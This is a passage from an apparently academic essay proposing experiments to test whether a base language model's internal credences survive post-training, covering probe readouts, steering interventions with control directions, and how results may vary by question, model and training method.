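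One branch of the experiment could deliberately teach the network a new estimate of its own accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It reports that the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training, and that estimates from a trained linear probe had a correlation of 0.73 afterwards. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence. If the base model's credences were still readable after such training, that would show that a network can learn a new estimate without losing the old one.

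If recovery fails at some point in training, that finding would apply only to the readout, model and kind of training tested. A more flexible readout, subject to the same controls, might still recover the credences later in the run. Commercial models may also have had much more reinforcement learning than any open checkpoint, so recovering credences from open checkpoints would not guarantee that they survive in commercial models.

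### Altering the recovered credence

An intervention can show whether the network uses the number that the readout finds. Suppose the readout gives York 60%, and researchers shift the hidden state until the readout gives York 30%. If the network uses this number as a credence, the model should become less likely to answer York and more likely to answer Glasgow. It should also now refuse a bet that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if York is right, and abstain when told to answer only if more than half sure. Its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

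It is hard to find a direction for the shift that isolates confidence. The direction that Kumaran and colleagues used to steer Gemma 3 27B may also reflect a general willingness to answer. They derived it from two groups of questions that differed in both the model's average confidence in its answer (64% and 29%) and its average probability of abstaining (12% and 27%). Miao and Ungar held the question fixed and subtracted hidden states under different instructions about how confident to be, but this isolates only a way of talking about confidence.

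A similar subtraction could isolate the credence. Researchers could look for pairs of paraphrases that give the base model different credences in York, such as 65% and 45%. Averaging the difference between the post-trained model's hidden states over many such pairs would give a direction tied to the base model's credence, with question and topic held fixed. They could also insert the base model's hidden state for uncertain answers into the post-trained model, as Du and colleagues did for clearly true and false statements.

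Each intervention needs a comparison with a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a network. It also needs a comparison with a change along the direction for the post-trained model's own confidence. If only the change along the confidence direction altered the model's bets and abstentions, its behavior would depend on a newer credence, and the base model's credence would be either present but unused or absent.

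A coordinated change in behaviour would be strong evidence that the network uses the signal, but it would not indicate where the signal came from unless the readout had already passed the tests of agreement. A null result might mean only that the researchers altered the wrong layer, or that the network stores a second copy of the credence elsewhere.

### Answers that differ by question, model or method

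Each of the five tests could give different results for different questions. Post-training may leave the base model's credences about obscure birthplaces untouched and replace those about popular misconceptions, which human raters often correct. Suppose a readout differs from the base model by 3 percentage points on 80% of questions and by 40 points on the rest. The average difference, 10.4 points, would look like a moderate loss on every question, even though most credences had survived and a minority had been replaced. Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of differences, separated by topic and by whether post-training covered the question.

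Models and training methods may differ just as much. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) post-trained three base models in five ways on corpora mixed in varying proportions, and measured how strongly the answer probabilities favoured one option, from 0 to 1. With a balanced mixture, this confidence fell below 0.25 after supervised tuning but stayed above 0.85 under one of the other methods. It also depended on the base model, at about 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B but close to 1 for Olmo 2 7B. The questions concerned values, and the measure covers only outputs. Still, Olmo 2 has the most useful set of open checkpoints for these tests, and if its confidence responds to training so differently, a result for Olmo 2 alone may not hold for the other models.
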